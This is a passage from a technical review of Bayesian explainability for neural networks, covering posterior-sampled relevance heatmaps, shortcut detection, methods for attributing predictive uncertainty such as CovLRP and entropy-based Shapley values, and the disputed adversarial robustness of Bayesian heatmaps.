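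A positive score at the 5th percentile means that about 95% of the sampled networks used the watermark as evidence for a horse. This rules out the possibility that the watermark stands out only because of a quirk in one heatmap, and Bykov and colleagues are right to treat its use as systematic. The agreement does not justify relying on the watermark, because every sampled network depends on the same training photographs. The posterior favours networks that predict the training labels well, and a watermark that appears mostly with horses helps them do so. More photographs from the same source would only strengthen the agreement among the networks.

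Sampled networks can also agree because of the sampling method. Suppose every training photograph of a horse has the watermark, and a network's output is the sum of the relevance of the horse's shape and the relevance of the watermark. Networks with relevances of 4 and 0, 3 and 1, 1 and 3, or 0 and 4 would all output 4 for these photographs and fit them equally well. A sampler that reached all four networks would show that the watermark's role is uncertain, with a minimum relevance of 0. A sampler that stayed near the third network would always give the watermark a relevance of about 3, making it look indispensable even though the first network doesn't use it.

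The horse experiment may have this problem, because if its samples came from MC dropout on a standard VGG-16, they all shared the layers that detect the watermark. A posterior can't be used to determine whether the watermark is a sound reason to predict a horse, since that depends on facts about horses. It is easy to test whether the watermark influences the prediction by erasing it, or by adding it to a photograph without a horse.

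Sampling is not always needed to find a shortcut. Hägele and colleagues placed a 5-by-5-pixel square in the corner of every cancer patch, in a colour so close to the tissue that it was sometimes hard to see. The trained network reached 100% accuracy on test patches with the same mark, and a single LRP heatmap was enough to show that it relied on the square.

### Finding and removing shortcuts in 2026

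A single heatmap can reveal a problem only if somebody looks at an affected image and recognises what is wrong. SpRAy was originally used to search a whole dataset for groups of images that a network classifies in different ways. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested it in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, published in April, on small datasets in which a shortcut usually accompanied one class. Groups that didn't follow this pattern had as few as eight training images.

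SpRAy worked well when the shortcut was the brightness of the background. It did much worse on faces with a watermark that was usually bolder when the person was smiling. SpRAy assigned 30 images to the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only 20% of them belonged there. For hair colour, where the shortcut was the person's gender, it produced no usable groups. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender usually had to draw the groups by hand, using knowledge of the shortcut that someone searching for an unknown one would not have.

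They then compared ways of correcting the networks. RR-ClArC retrains a network with a penalty for responding to the shortcut, and needs to know which images contain it. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates altered images that change the network's decision. A teacher picks out those in which the true class has stayed the same, and the network trains on them with the original label. The table shows the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut, in percent:

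| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC, true groups | RR-ClArC, SpRAy groups | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background | 51.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, watermark | 51.3 | 68.7 | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7 | 74.5 | none | 79.1 |
| Follicle maturity, follicle size | 72.5 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 83.9 |
| Breast cancer, colour of the stain | 75.4 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 |

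The first three rows and the last each show results for one of a dataset's two versions. CFKD was best on six of the nine versions overall. It failed on the breast cancer images in the last row, and Delzer and Bender could not determine why, because judging the altered tissue requires expert knowledge.

The comparison also favours CFKD because its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on data without the shortcut, and the other methods had no such help. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. All the results come from one architecture, ResNet-18, with a single intended shortcut per dataset.

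Ordinary validation would have missed most of these problems. On the first task, the uncorrected network scored 97.5% on validation images that contained the same shortcut, but 51.1% when all four groups were equally common. Even a validation score that weighted the groups equally was unreliable, because some groups had only two validation images. None of the methods in the study sampled networks from a posterior, so the study doesn't show whether percentile heatmaps would reveal shortcuts that single heatmaps do not.

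## Explaining the uncertainty of the prediction itself

Percentile heatmaps show how stable each pixel's relevance is across networks, but not which pixels make the prediction uncertain. Bley and colleagues introduced CovLRP in 2024 to identify those pixels. It uses the same sampled heatmaps to compute the covariance of the relevance scores, which measures how the scores of two features vary together.

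### From a variance to a matrix of feature pairs

Suppose $M$ networks have outputs $y_1, \ldots, y_M$ with mean $\bar{y}$. Bley and colleagues rewrite the variance of these outputs, their measure of uncertainty, as a sum of products:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M} \sum_m (y_m - \bar{y})^2 = \sum_{m, m'} b_{mm'}\, y_m y_{m'}.$$

The coefficient $b_{mm'}$ is $\frac{1}{M} - \frac{1}{M^2}$ when $m$ and $m'$ are the same network, and $-\frac{1}{M^2}$ otherwise. We therefore only need to explain each product and add up the explanations, weighted by these coefficients.

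LRP already divides each output into relevance scores. Write $R_i^{(m)}$ for the relevance of feature $i$ in network $m$. If relevance is conserved, multiplying two outputs gives

$$y_m y_{m'} = \Big(\sum_i R_i^{(m)}\Big)\Big(\sum_j R_j^{(m')}\Big) = \sum_{i,j} R_i^{(m)} R_j^{(m')}.$$

Each term on the right belongs to a pair of features. In the four-heatmap example, networks 1 and 4 have outputs of 2 and 4, whose product is $(-4 + 6)(2 + 2) = -8 - 8 + 12 + 12 = 8$. CovLRP assigns each of the four products in this sum to its own pair of features.

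The 8 could be divided in other ways and still have the right total. Bley and colleagues justify their division by noting that the product of two linear models is a sum of terms that each contain two features. Their division also gives zero to every pair that includes a feature with no relevance in any network.

Adding up the terms for features $i$ and $j$ over all pairs of networks gives

$$C_{ij} = \sum_{m,m'} b_{mm'}\, R_i^{(m)} R_j^{(m')} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(R_i^{(m)} - \bar{R}_i\big)\big(R_j^{(m)} - \bar{R}_j\big),$$

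which is the covariance of the two features' relevance scores. The entries of this matrix add up to the variance of the prediction:

$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \Big(\sum_i \big(R_i^{(m)} - \bar{R}_i\big)\Big)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (y_m - \bar{y})^2 = s^2.$$

The second step holds because each network's relevance scores add up to its output, and the mean scores add up to the mean output. The step fails if biases absorb relevance. Suppose each input feature has the same relevance in two networks, but the biases absorb a relevance of 1 in the first network and 3 in the second. The output variance is then 1, but every entry of the matrix is zero. The gamma rule that Bley and colleagues use includes the bias in its denominator, so their matrices can miss some of the variance. Treating the biases as one extra feature would recover the missing variance.

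### Large disagreement behind a stable prediction

For the four heatmaps, the matrix is:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 5 | −3.5 |
| $x_2$ | −3.5 | 2.5 |

The relevance of $x_1$ has a variance of 5 and that of $x_2$ a variance of 2.5. The covariance of −3.5 appears twice, so the total is $5 + 2.5 - 7 = 0.5$. The outputs 2, 3, 3 and 4 also have a variance of 0.5.

The two variances alone add up to 7.5, fifteen times the variance of the output. The relevance of each feature can vary much more across the networks than the output does because the changes nearly cancel when the two relevances are added. From network 1 to network 4, the relevance of $x_1$ rises by 6 while that of $x_2$ falls by 4, so the output rises by only 2.

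The networks may agree less if the input changes. Suppose the four networks are linear, so that setting a feature to zero removes only that feature's relevance. Without $x_1$, the outputs would be 6, 5, 3 and 2, and their variance would rise from 0.5 to 2.5. Without $x_2$, the variance would rise to 5. Low variance can therefore depend on two features appearing in their usual combination.

### Reducing the matrix to one score per feature

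A photograph with 50,176 pixels would have a matrix of 2.5 billion entries. Bley and colleagues therefore offer two summaries with one score per feature. The diagonal summary keeps each feature's own variance and leaves out the interactions. Its scores, (5, 2.5) in this example, are never negative.

The marginal summary also gives each feature half of every interaction it takes part in, which amounts to adding up its row of the matrix:

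$$r_i^{\text{marg}} = \sum_j C_{ij} = \mathrm{Cov}_m\big(R_i^{(m)},\, y_m\big).$$

The second equality, which again requires conservation, lets a program compute the scores without storing the full matrix. In the example, the scores are $5 - 3.5 = 1.5$ and $2.5 - 3.5 = -1$, which add up to the output variance of 0.5. The score of $x_2$ is negative because $x_2$ has lower relevance in the networks with higher outputs, which brings the outputs closer together.

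Marginal scores describe small changes better than large ones. In the linear example, shrinking $x_1$ by 30% lowers the variance from 0.5 to 0.05, as its positive score suggests, but setting it to zero raises the variance to 2.5.

The diagonal scores are the squares of the standard deviations that other methods use to measure how uncertain an explanation is. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series* (2020) computes these standard deviations for an ensemble. Like Fischer and Schneider's method, it first rescales the relevance scores, so their covariances no longer add up to the variance of the prediction.

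### A benchmark on seven datasets

Bley and colleagues tested the method on seven regression datasets, including house prices, wine quality and bicycle rentals. For each dataset, they trained an ensemble of ten ReLU networks with three hidden layers. They also trained a single network with a dropout rate of 0.1 and drew ten samples from it with MC dropout.

The test was a form of pixel-flipping for tabular data. It replaced features in order of their uncertainty scores and recorded how fast the output variance fell. The replacements were random values consistent with the features still in place. Each result is the area under the variance curve, averaged over the 100 test examples with the highest variance, and a smaller area is better.

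| Method | Ensemble | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CovLRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP, marginal | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP applied to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Covariance of gradient times input, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Covariance of gradient times input, marginal | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Gradient times input | 0.338 | 0.432 |
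| Gradient | 0.482 | 0.510 |

The last four methods explain the variance directly, as if it were an ordinary output. To do the same with LRP, Bley and colleagues added a layer that computes the variance from the networks' outputs. LRP then assigns each network $(y_m - \bar{y})^2 / M$ as relevance and divides it among the inputs in the proportions of that network's heatmap. For the four heatmaps, this gives −0.375 for $x_1$ and 0.875 for $x_2$. Networks 2 and 3 contribute nothing because both output the mean of 3, although their heatmaps differ. CovLRP does include that difference, and its diagonal summary ranks $x_1$ first.

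CovLRP with the diagonal summary has the best average in both columns, but not the best result on every dataset. With the ensemble, Shapley sampling (0.357) and the marginal summary (0.372) both did better than the diagonal summary (0.375) on kin8nm, which simulates a robot arm. With MC dropout, the diagonal covariance of gradient times input did better than CovLRP on bicycle rentals (0.584 compared with 0.594) and tied with it on two other datasets. Bley and colleagues call the advantage systematic, which these exceptions contradict. They also report no error margins, so a difference of 0.01 may be due to chance.

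Most of the gain comes from leaving out the interactions. For ensembles, the marginal version of CovLRP is only 0.004 better than LRP applied to the variance. With gradient times input, the marginal covariance brings no gain, because in ReLU networks without biases, explaining the variance directly gives exactly twice the marginal scores and therefore ranks the features identically.

Bley and colleagues suggest that interactions stop being informative once the test has replaced several features, because the altered input is then far from the original. The linear example fits this explanation, since its marginal scores held for a small change but not for a large one. The benchmark may therefore favour the diagonal summary partly because it makes large changes to the input. Still, only the marginal summary's scores add up to the uncertainty.

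Schiller and colleagues independently tested the diagonal summary with five attribution methods on wine data and four on handwritten digits. In the feature-flipping test on the wine data with MC dropout, LRP (1.115), integrated gradients (1.119) and gradient times input (1.124) scored almost the same. Sampled Shapley values (1.219) and LIME (1.209), which both add variation from random sampling, did somewhat worse. When they repeated the calculation with new random seeds, the ranking of features stayed almost the same for LRP (correlation 0.96), but the rankings from Shapley sampling were almost unrelated (0.005).

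In another test, Schiller and colleagues moved one wine measurement to four standard deviations above its mean, which should make it a larger source of uncertainty. LRP did rank the measurement higher. But when they inverted the colours of small patches in the digit images, every method ranked the patches lower. They could not tell whether the attributions or the test was at fault. They also distrust feature flipping on the digits, because replacing pixels can create unfamiliar images and so add uncertainty.

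### Hats and eyeglasses missing from the training data

Bley and colleagues used CelebA to test whether CovLRP can show what is missing from a training set. They removed every picture with eyeglasses from the training data and trained five VGG-16 networks to classify photographs of celebrities as male or female. They then fine-tuned a copy of the ensemble on the removed pictures, and repeated the experiment with hats. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy from 97.9% to 98.2% for eyeglasses and from 98.0% to 98.3% for hats.

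Masks in the test images mark hats, eyeglasses, hair and other parts, so Bley and colleagues could add up the uncertainty scores within each part. The missing item was a main source of uncertainty before fine-tuning, but its contribution fell sharply afterwards.

Each experiment used only the 100 pictures with the missing item whose uncertainty had fallen most after fine-tuning, so the item was especially likely to be the cause of the uncertainty. The result shows that CovLRP can find a missing feature when that feature causes the uncertainty, but not how often it would identify the right cause in an arbitrary uncertain picture. The study also doesn't compare CovLRP with an ordinary LRP heatmap, which might have highlighted the hats too.

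### German electricity prices during a storm

In the second study, an ensemble of ten convolutional networks predicted the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices in Germany. The inputs were past prices, renewable production and electricity demand, plus forecasts of production and demand. Bley and colleagues summed the variances of the 24 predicted prices and also summed their covariance matrices.

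The gamma rule, like LRP-0, gives no relevance to an input of zero, so they first replaced every value $x$ with four values, $1 - x$, $1 + x$, $2 - x$ and $2 + x$, which cannot all be zero.

The analysis focused on 9 to 11 February 2020, when storm Sabine caused extremely high wind power production. Negative past prices, high renewable production and low demand contributed to the uncertainty. High production and low demand also interacted strongly around midnight, so Bley and colleagues considered residual demand, which is demand minus renewable production. When residual demand is low, fossil power plants have to cut their output, which is expensive, and some producers may prefer to sell below cost. Prices then become more volatile.

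Across February 2020, the ensemble's uncertainty was higher when residual demand was lower. This only weakly confirms the hypothesis, because the month includes the storm that suggested it. Bley and colleagues also use disagreement between networks as a measure of price volatility, but the two can differ. If low residual demand was rare in the 2019 training data, the networks might disagree because they were trained on few such examples, even if prices on those days were predictable. Checking how much prices swung on days with low residual demand would help to show whether the disagreement reflects volatility or scarce data.

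### Attributing entropy with gradients

CovLRP explains only disagreement between networks, so it leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, which methods based on entropy can also explain.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, proposed UA-Backprop, which passes the entropy back in three steps:

1. Divide the uncertainty among the classes. If $\bar{p}_c$ is the mean probability of class $c$, its share of the total entropy is $-\bar{p}_c \log \bar{p}_c$. Its aleatoric share is the average of $-p_c \log p_c$ over the networks, and its epistemic share is the difference.
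2. Pass each class's share to the logits, using the gradient of the softmax to set the proportions.
3. Pass each logit's share to the pixels, in proportion to a positive heatmap based on gradients.

In the earlier example of two networks that are each certain of a different class, each class receives half of the one bit of epistemic uncertainty. The pixel scores add up to the uncertainty because every step divides it in proportions that add up to one. As with conservation in LRP, the scores can have the correct total and still be assigned to the wrong pixels. A pixel with the same influence in every network still receives some of the epistemic uncertainty in step 3, whereas its diagonal CovLRP score is zero.

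Wang and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring pixels of uncertain images from four datasets and measured how far the epistemic uncertainty fell. UA-Backprop had the best average reduction, 0.607, compared with 0.581 for a variant of integrated gradients that uses blurred images. But UA-Backprop was best in only one of the eight individual comparisons, and the variant was best in five. Wang and colleagues wrote that LRP had no direct extension to uncertainty. CovLRP has since provided one for variance, though not for entropy, and neither paper compares UA-Backprop with CovLRP.

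### Hiding part of the image

An earlier method, from Chai (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, hides one patch of an image at a time. Its score is the uncertainty with the patch visible minus the uncertainty with the patch unknown:

$$\Delta U_i = U(x) - U(x_{-i}).$$

A positive score means that the prediction is less certain when the patch is known. To simulate an unknown patch, the method fills it with random values that fit the surrounding pixels and averages the predictions. The same formula works for total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

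In hard images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the main object usually lowered the aleatoric uncertainty, while the background raised the epistemic uncertainty. Chai suggests that the grey water around a ship in one picture raised the uncertainty because most ships in the training data appear on blue backgrounds. Chai also trained networks with between 10% and 100% of the ship pictures and tested them on another ship. With few ship pictures in training, much of the image raised the epistemic uncertainty, and this effect faded as the number grew.

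These results are examples, without a numerical test. The method also needs many runs, one for each combination of patch, filling and sampled network. Like other methods that remove one feature at a time, it can miss objects that can replace each other, such as two cars in one image. Chai preferred this approach to the gradient of the uncertainty, which gave neighbouring pixels very different scores and produced a separate map for each colour channel.

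### Changing the input until the network is certain

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduces CLUE, a method that searches for a similar input about which the Bayesian network would be more certain. For an ambiguous handwritten digit, the result might be the same digit with its lower part redrawn, and the difference between the two images serves as the explanation.

Searching directly over pixels tends to produce noise that lowers the uncertainty without making the digit any clearer. CLUE therefore uses a generative model with an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code $z$, and a decoder $\mu$, which turns a code back into a plausible image. Starting from the code of the original image $x_0$, it minimises

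$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{H}\big(y \mid \mu(z)\big) + d\big(\mu(z),\, x_0\big),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the uncertainty about the new image and $d$ is its distance from the original. The search takes at most 35 steps.

Antorán and colleagues report a user study in which these explanations helped people predict which new inputs would make the network uncertain. Few other methods for explaining uncertainty have such evidence. One input can have several good explanations, so *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) looks for a varied set of them within a fixed distance of the original code.

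The generative model limits how good CLUE's explanations can be. In the blurring test by Wang and colleagues, CLUE was among the best methods on handwritten digits, reducing uncertainty by 0.874 when they blurred up to 5% of the pixels. On CIFAR-100 photographs, the reduction was only 0.148, compared with 0.302 for UA-Backprop.

### Shapley values for entropy

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara et al., 2023) starts with an example in which $Y$ has mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. Shapley values for the predicted mean attribute the prediction entirely to $X$, although $Z$ determines how uncertain it is. CovLRP would also miss $Z$, because networks that had learned the mean perfectly would all output $X$, so the variance between them would be zero.

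Watson and colleagues instead apply Shapley values to the entropy of the prediction. In the version they use for their experiments, the scores add up to the entropy for this input minus the average entropy. If these are 0.9 and 0.3 bits, the scores add up to 0.6 bits. A feature with a negative score makes the prediction more certain. With an ensemble or MC dropout, one can compute separate scores for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

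The method was tested on synthetic data in which five features determined the mean of the outcome and five others determined its noise. The noise features received scores close to zero for the predicted mean, as did the mean features for the uncertainty. When noise was added to one feature in four real datasets, the method attributed the extra entropy to that feature.

The approach works with any model that provides an uncertainty estimate. However, it requires as much computation as Shapley values usually do, whereas CovLRP requires only one backward pass per network.

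### Newer targets in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly differ in which measure of uncertainty they attribute. According to Schiller and colleagues, Iversen and colleagues (2025) add an output neuron that predicts the noise in the data and explain that neuron with ordinary attribution methods. This would let LRP explain aleatoric uncertainty without a covariance.

*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado et al., 2025) uses Shapley values to explain the width and bounds of conformal prediction intervals. These intervals are calibrated on separate data to contain the true value with a chosen frequency, such as 90%.

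*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty among classes instead of input features. The share of class $k$ is the variance of its probability divided by twice its mean probability. If two networks give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, class A receives 0.029 and class B receives 0.067. Class B receives more because it has the same variance but a lower mean. A doctor could use this to see whether the networks disagree about a dangerous diagnosis or a harmless one.

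*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (August 2026) measures uncertainty by how badly a model reconstructs the input, so each feature's reconstruction error is also its uncertainty score. A second version discounts these errors using the features' attribution scores for the prediction.

*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (September 2026) extends the entropy approach to predictions with several related outputs, such as prices for consecutive hours. It separates a feature's effect on the uncertainty of each output from its effect on how the outputs depend on one another. Bley and colleagues could not make this distinction in their electricity study because they added up the variances of the 24 hours and ignored whether the prices would rise and fall together.

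## Checking whether Bayesian heatmaps are more reliable

Sampling a posterior could make heatmaps more reliable in two ways. The average heatmap might be more stable, so that a tiny change to the image does not rearrange it, but the evidence for this is disputed. The spread of the samples might also show how far to trust each score. The natural test of this is calibration, which means that a feature's true relevance should fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles of its sampled scores about 90% of the time.

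### Comparing heatmaps before and after an attack

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly, in a direction that makes the network more likely to fail. Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, compared heatmaps before and after such attacks for ordinary and Bayesian networks. From each heatmap they take the $k$ percent of pixels with the largest absolute relevance, $\text{Top}_k$, and measure how many the original image $x$ and the attacked image $\tilde{x}$ have in common:

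$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|\text{Top}_k(R(x)) \cap \text{Top}_k(R(\tilde{x}))|}{|\text{Top}_k(R(x))|}.$$

The overlap is 1 if both heatmaps highlight the same pixels. Two unrelated heatmaps would have an overlap of about 0.3 at $k = 30$ by chance.

In the example that opens the May 2021 preprint, the overlap was 0.58 for the ordinary network and 0.93 for the Bayesian one. A later version of the paper uses a different example, a handwritten digit, with overlaps of 0.46 and 0.68 at $k = 30$. The Bayesian network's advantage thus varies a lot between images, and single examples give little indication of its usual size.

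The main experiment used 500 test images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and sampled networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) or variational inference. One of the attacks, FGSM, moves every pixel by the same amount $\delta$ in the direction given by the sign of the gradient of the training loss $\ell$:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \delta\, \mathrm{sgn} \sum_m \nabla_x \ell(x, W_m).$$

The other, PGD, takes many smaller steps of this kind. Neither could change a pixel by more than 0.25, where pixel values normally range from 0 to 1. The overlap was close to 1 for the Bayesian networks and much lower for ordinary networks with the same layers, especially for the top 10% of pixels. The overlap rose as the number of posterior samples grew from 10 to 100. The pattern was the same for the epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules.

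Carbone and colleagues describe averaging the heatmaps and then measuring the overlap, but their formula averages the overlaps of the single networks, so it is unclear which calculation to use to reproduce these figures. Suppose two networks give two pixels the relevances (5, 0) and (0, 3), and an attack swaps the two networks' heatmaps. The top pixel changes in each network, so averaging the overlaps gives 0. The mean heatmap is (2.5, 1.5) before and after the attack, so measuring its overlap gives 1.

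On CIFAR-10, a Bayesian ResNet was only slightly more stable than an ordinary one. Carbone and colleagues suspect that variational inference approximated the posterior poorly in such a deep network.

High stability is also not always desirable. A heatmap that ignored the image would have a perfect overlap, and if an attack makes the network rely on new pixels, a faithful heatmap should show them. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) relies on this to find the limited number of artificial reflections that an attack adds to radar images. It divides each pixel's mean across a Bayesian network's heatmaps by its standard deviation. The method does not work against PGD, which spreads its changes over the whole image. It also uses Guided Backprop, whose heatmaps stay the same when the last layer's weights are randomized, so a highlighted reflection may not be what misled the classifier.

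### Why averaging might cancel the attack

Realistic images fill only a small part, called the data manifold, of the space of all possible pixel values. Training data determine how the model's output should change along this manifold but not how it changes when an image leaves it, and attacks exploit the changes that occur off the manifold.

Suppose every training input has the form $(x_1, 0)$. The networks $x_1 + 5x_2$ and $x_1 - 5x_2$ then fit the data equally well. An attack on either network alone would change $x_2$, because the output is five times as sensitive to $x_2$ as to $x_1$. But the mean gradient of the two networks is $(1, 0)$, so an attack using this gradient would leave $x_2$ unchanged.

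Carbone and colleagues argue that this cancellation is general. For every network there is another with the same outputs on the manifold and the opposite gradient $\nabla_x^\perp$ at right angles to it, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{W}\big[\nabla_x^\perp f_W(x)\big] = 0.$$

The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, infinite training data, complete convergence and a prior that favours no network over another. It applies only to inputs on the manifold.

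The cancellation also requires the two opposite networks to be equally probable. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) state this condition in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* and prove the cancellation for the narrower case where the manifold is a flat subspace, such as a line or a plane. They also tested it on data along a line. With 512 hidden neurons, the average gradient at right angles to the line was between 0.013 and 0.048 for networks sampled with HMC, depending on the assumed noise, and 0.123 for an ordinary network. The gradient along the line was above 1 in every case.

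The theorem concerns the mean gradient, so it applies to the mean heatmap only for rules that amount to gradient times input. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that the variance of the gradient does not vanish. At $(1, 0.1)$, the two networks above have LRP-0 heatmaps of $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$. Their mean is $(1, 0)$, but intersection and union heatmaps would still show the extremes of −0.5 and 0.5 for the relevance of $x_2$. An attacked image also usually lies off the manifold, where the theorem does not apply.

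### The re-evaluation of Bayesian robustness

The heatmap study builds on a 2020 paper, also led by Carbone, that reported that the predictions of Bayesian networks resist attacks. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined its public code, corrected the errors they found and repeated the test on MNIST. The figures are accuracies under attack, in percent:

| Sampling method | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
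|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0 | 11.62 | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Variational inference | 93.6 | 51.45 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

Without an attack, the HMC networks had 95.89% accuracy in the re-evaluation. Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks. Under PGD, accuracy on MNIST fell to 0.57% for the HMC network and 1.10% for an ordinary one, so the Bayesian network had no advantage.

One error was to average the gradients of the sampled networks. A Bayesian classifier averages probabilities, so an attacker should use the gradient of the loss computed from the averaged probabilities. This gradient and the average of the networks' gradients can have opposite signs. Suppose two networks give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, for a mean of 0.55. If $x$ rises by 1, the logit difference in favour of the correct class rises by 10 in the first network and falls by 4 in the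 second. The loss gradients are then −1 and 3.2, with a mean of 1.1, so an attack based on averaged gradients raises $x$. Raising it by 0.2 only reduces the mean probability to 0.54, whereas lowering it by 0.2 reduces the mean to 0.45 and changes the prediction.

The code also applied softmax twice. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, which shrinks the differences that an attack relies on. The networks' logits were so large that many gradients came out as exactly zero in floating-point arithmetic.

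Feng and colleagues observe that the theory, which they do not contest for infinitely wide networks, does not seem to describe the networks people train. Their HMC networks had only about 100,000 weights, so it is still unknown whether larger networks sampled with HMC are robust.

Bortolussi and colleagues still report an advantage on MNIST. In their test, PGD failed on 86.4% of images with HMC, 50.8% with variational inference and 33.4% with ordinary training. However, they limited changes to 0.1 per pixel, whereas Feng and colleagues allowed 0.3, and they describe the same averaging of gradients. Feng and colleagues also tried smaller changes and found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks. Better evidence for Bayesian robustness comes from the ZOO attack, which estimates the gradient by querying the averaged prediction and was also less effective against the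 Bayesian networks. Averaging gradients cannot explain that result, but probabilities very close to 0 or 1 might, because they hardly change when a query alters the image slightly.

### What this means for the heatmap study

The FGSM formula in the heatmap study adds up the gradients of the sampled networks, a practice that Feng and colleagues criticise. Its attacks on Bayesian networks may therefore have been weaker than its attacks on ordinary ones, and the near-perfect overlaps do not show what a competent attacker could do. If the gradient is exactly zero, its sign is also zero, so the attack leaves the image unchanged and the overlap is automatically 1. Feng and colleagues did not examine the heatmap study's code, so it is unclear whether the other two errors affected it.

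Carbone and colleagues also found that, in Bayesian networks, heatmap stability correlated strongly and positively with prediction stability. An attack strong enough to change the prediction would therefore probably change the heatmap too, which is a reason to doubt the heatmap's reliability.

This does not prove that Bayesian heatmaps are as unstable as ordinary ones. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy and uncertainty, not relevance, and a heatmap can stay much the same when the class changes. With the alpha-beta rule at α = 1, for instance, it often looks almost the same whichever class it explains. The study's finding that ordinary networks' heatmaps changed considerably even when their predictions hardly changed also remains credible, because it does not involve averaging gradients.

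Nobody seems to have published a corrected rerun. Such a rerun would have to attack the loss of the averaged prediction, confirm that the gradients are not zero and report how far the pixels moved. It should also attack the heatmap itself, as the later version of the heatmap study does. That version still finds Bayesian heatmaps more stable, but the choice of target matters. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) reports that attacks on the ranking of the features manipulate explanations more effectively than attacks that only maximise the numerical distance between heatmaps.

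Attacking a heatmap requires the gradient of the relevance scores. In a ReLU network, the gradient of the output is constant within each linear region, so it does little to help predict where the heatmap will change. In one of their attacks, Carbone and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, while searching for the new image.

A rerun also needs two controls. The first is random noise of the same size as the attack, which would show how much of the change in the heatmaps is due to the attack's direction. This matters for digits because LRP-0 and the epsilon rule give a black pixel of value zero no relevance, so any noise that brightens the background can create relevance there. The second is an ordinary network whose heatmaps are averaged over noisy inputs. If its heatmaps were equally stable, the stability of the Bayesian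 heatmaps would come from averaging rather than from the posterior.

These tests are still needed when the network is certain of its prediction. Feng and colleagues found that PGD often left Bayesian networks more certain about attacked images than about clean ones, even though the attack was designed only to cause a wrong prediction. A user who kept only the heatmaps of confident predictions could therefore discard the clean images and keep the attacked ones.

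### Are the relevance intervals the right width?

A heatmap can be perfectly stable and still come with intervals that are far too narrow. Checking their width requires a model whose true relevances are known:

1. Choose a function and a noise level, and calculate the true relevance of each feature for one input.
2. Generate a training set, fit the Bayesian network and explain the input with 100 posterior samples.
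3. Record which true relevances lie between the 5th and 95th percentiles.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new training sets.

About 90% of the true relevances should fall inside their intervals, a share called the coverage. With 200 training sets, a feature's coverage has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. The average width of the intervals matters too, since an interval from −1,000 to 1,000 would nearly always contain the true value.

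A linear model shows how the test can detect intervals that are too narrow. For $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the true relevances are $w_1 x_1$ and $w_2 x_2$. If the prior is vague and the noise level is known, 90% intervals from exact posterior samples contain the true relevance 90% of the time. If the two features have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, the data determine the sum of the weights much better than either weight alone. Variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight cannot represent this dependence between the weights, and it shrinks each weight's standard deviation to $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} = 0.44$ of the correct value. Its nominal 90% intervals therefore contain the true relevance only 53% of the time.

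Checking the predictions would not reveal the problem. At $(1, 1)$, the same approximation makes the output look 38% *more* uncertain than it should. Calibrated predictions therefore do not guarantee calibrated heatmaps, and narrowing the posterior to correct the predictions would make the relevance intervals even worse.

MC dropout has a similar problem, because its intervals widen with the dropout rate even if the data stay the same. A coverage test could help choose the rate, but a rate that works for a small simulated problem may not suit photographs.

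The source of the true function also affects what the test measures. If the experimenter draws a new true network from the prior for each training set, exact posterior sampling must reach 90% coverage on average, so any shortfall comes from the sampling method. Using one realistic function throughout also tests the prior and the architecture, which is closer to what users need to know. The Lorenz-63 equations that Higgs and colleagues used would suit this second version because they provide reference scores for a nonlinear system.

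For some propagation rules, an input has no single true relevance to a function. The gamma rule, for example, gave the first input a relevance of 1.5 in one network and 1.6 in another that computes exactly the same function. A sampler could learn the function perfectly and still return a narrow interval around 1.6 that excludes a "true" value of 1.5. With such rules, the test needs a specified reference network, and low coverage may only mean that the sampled networks compute the right function in a different way.

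### Variation that the posterior leaves out

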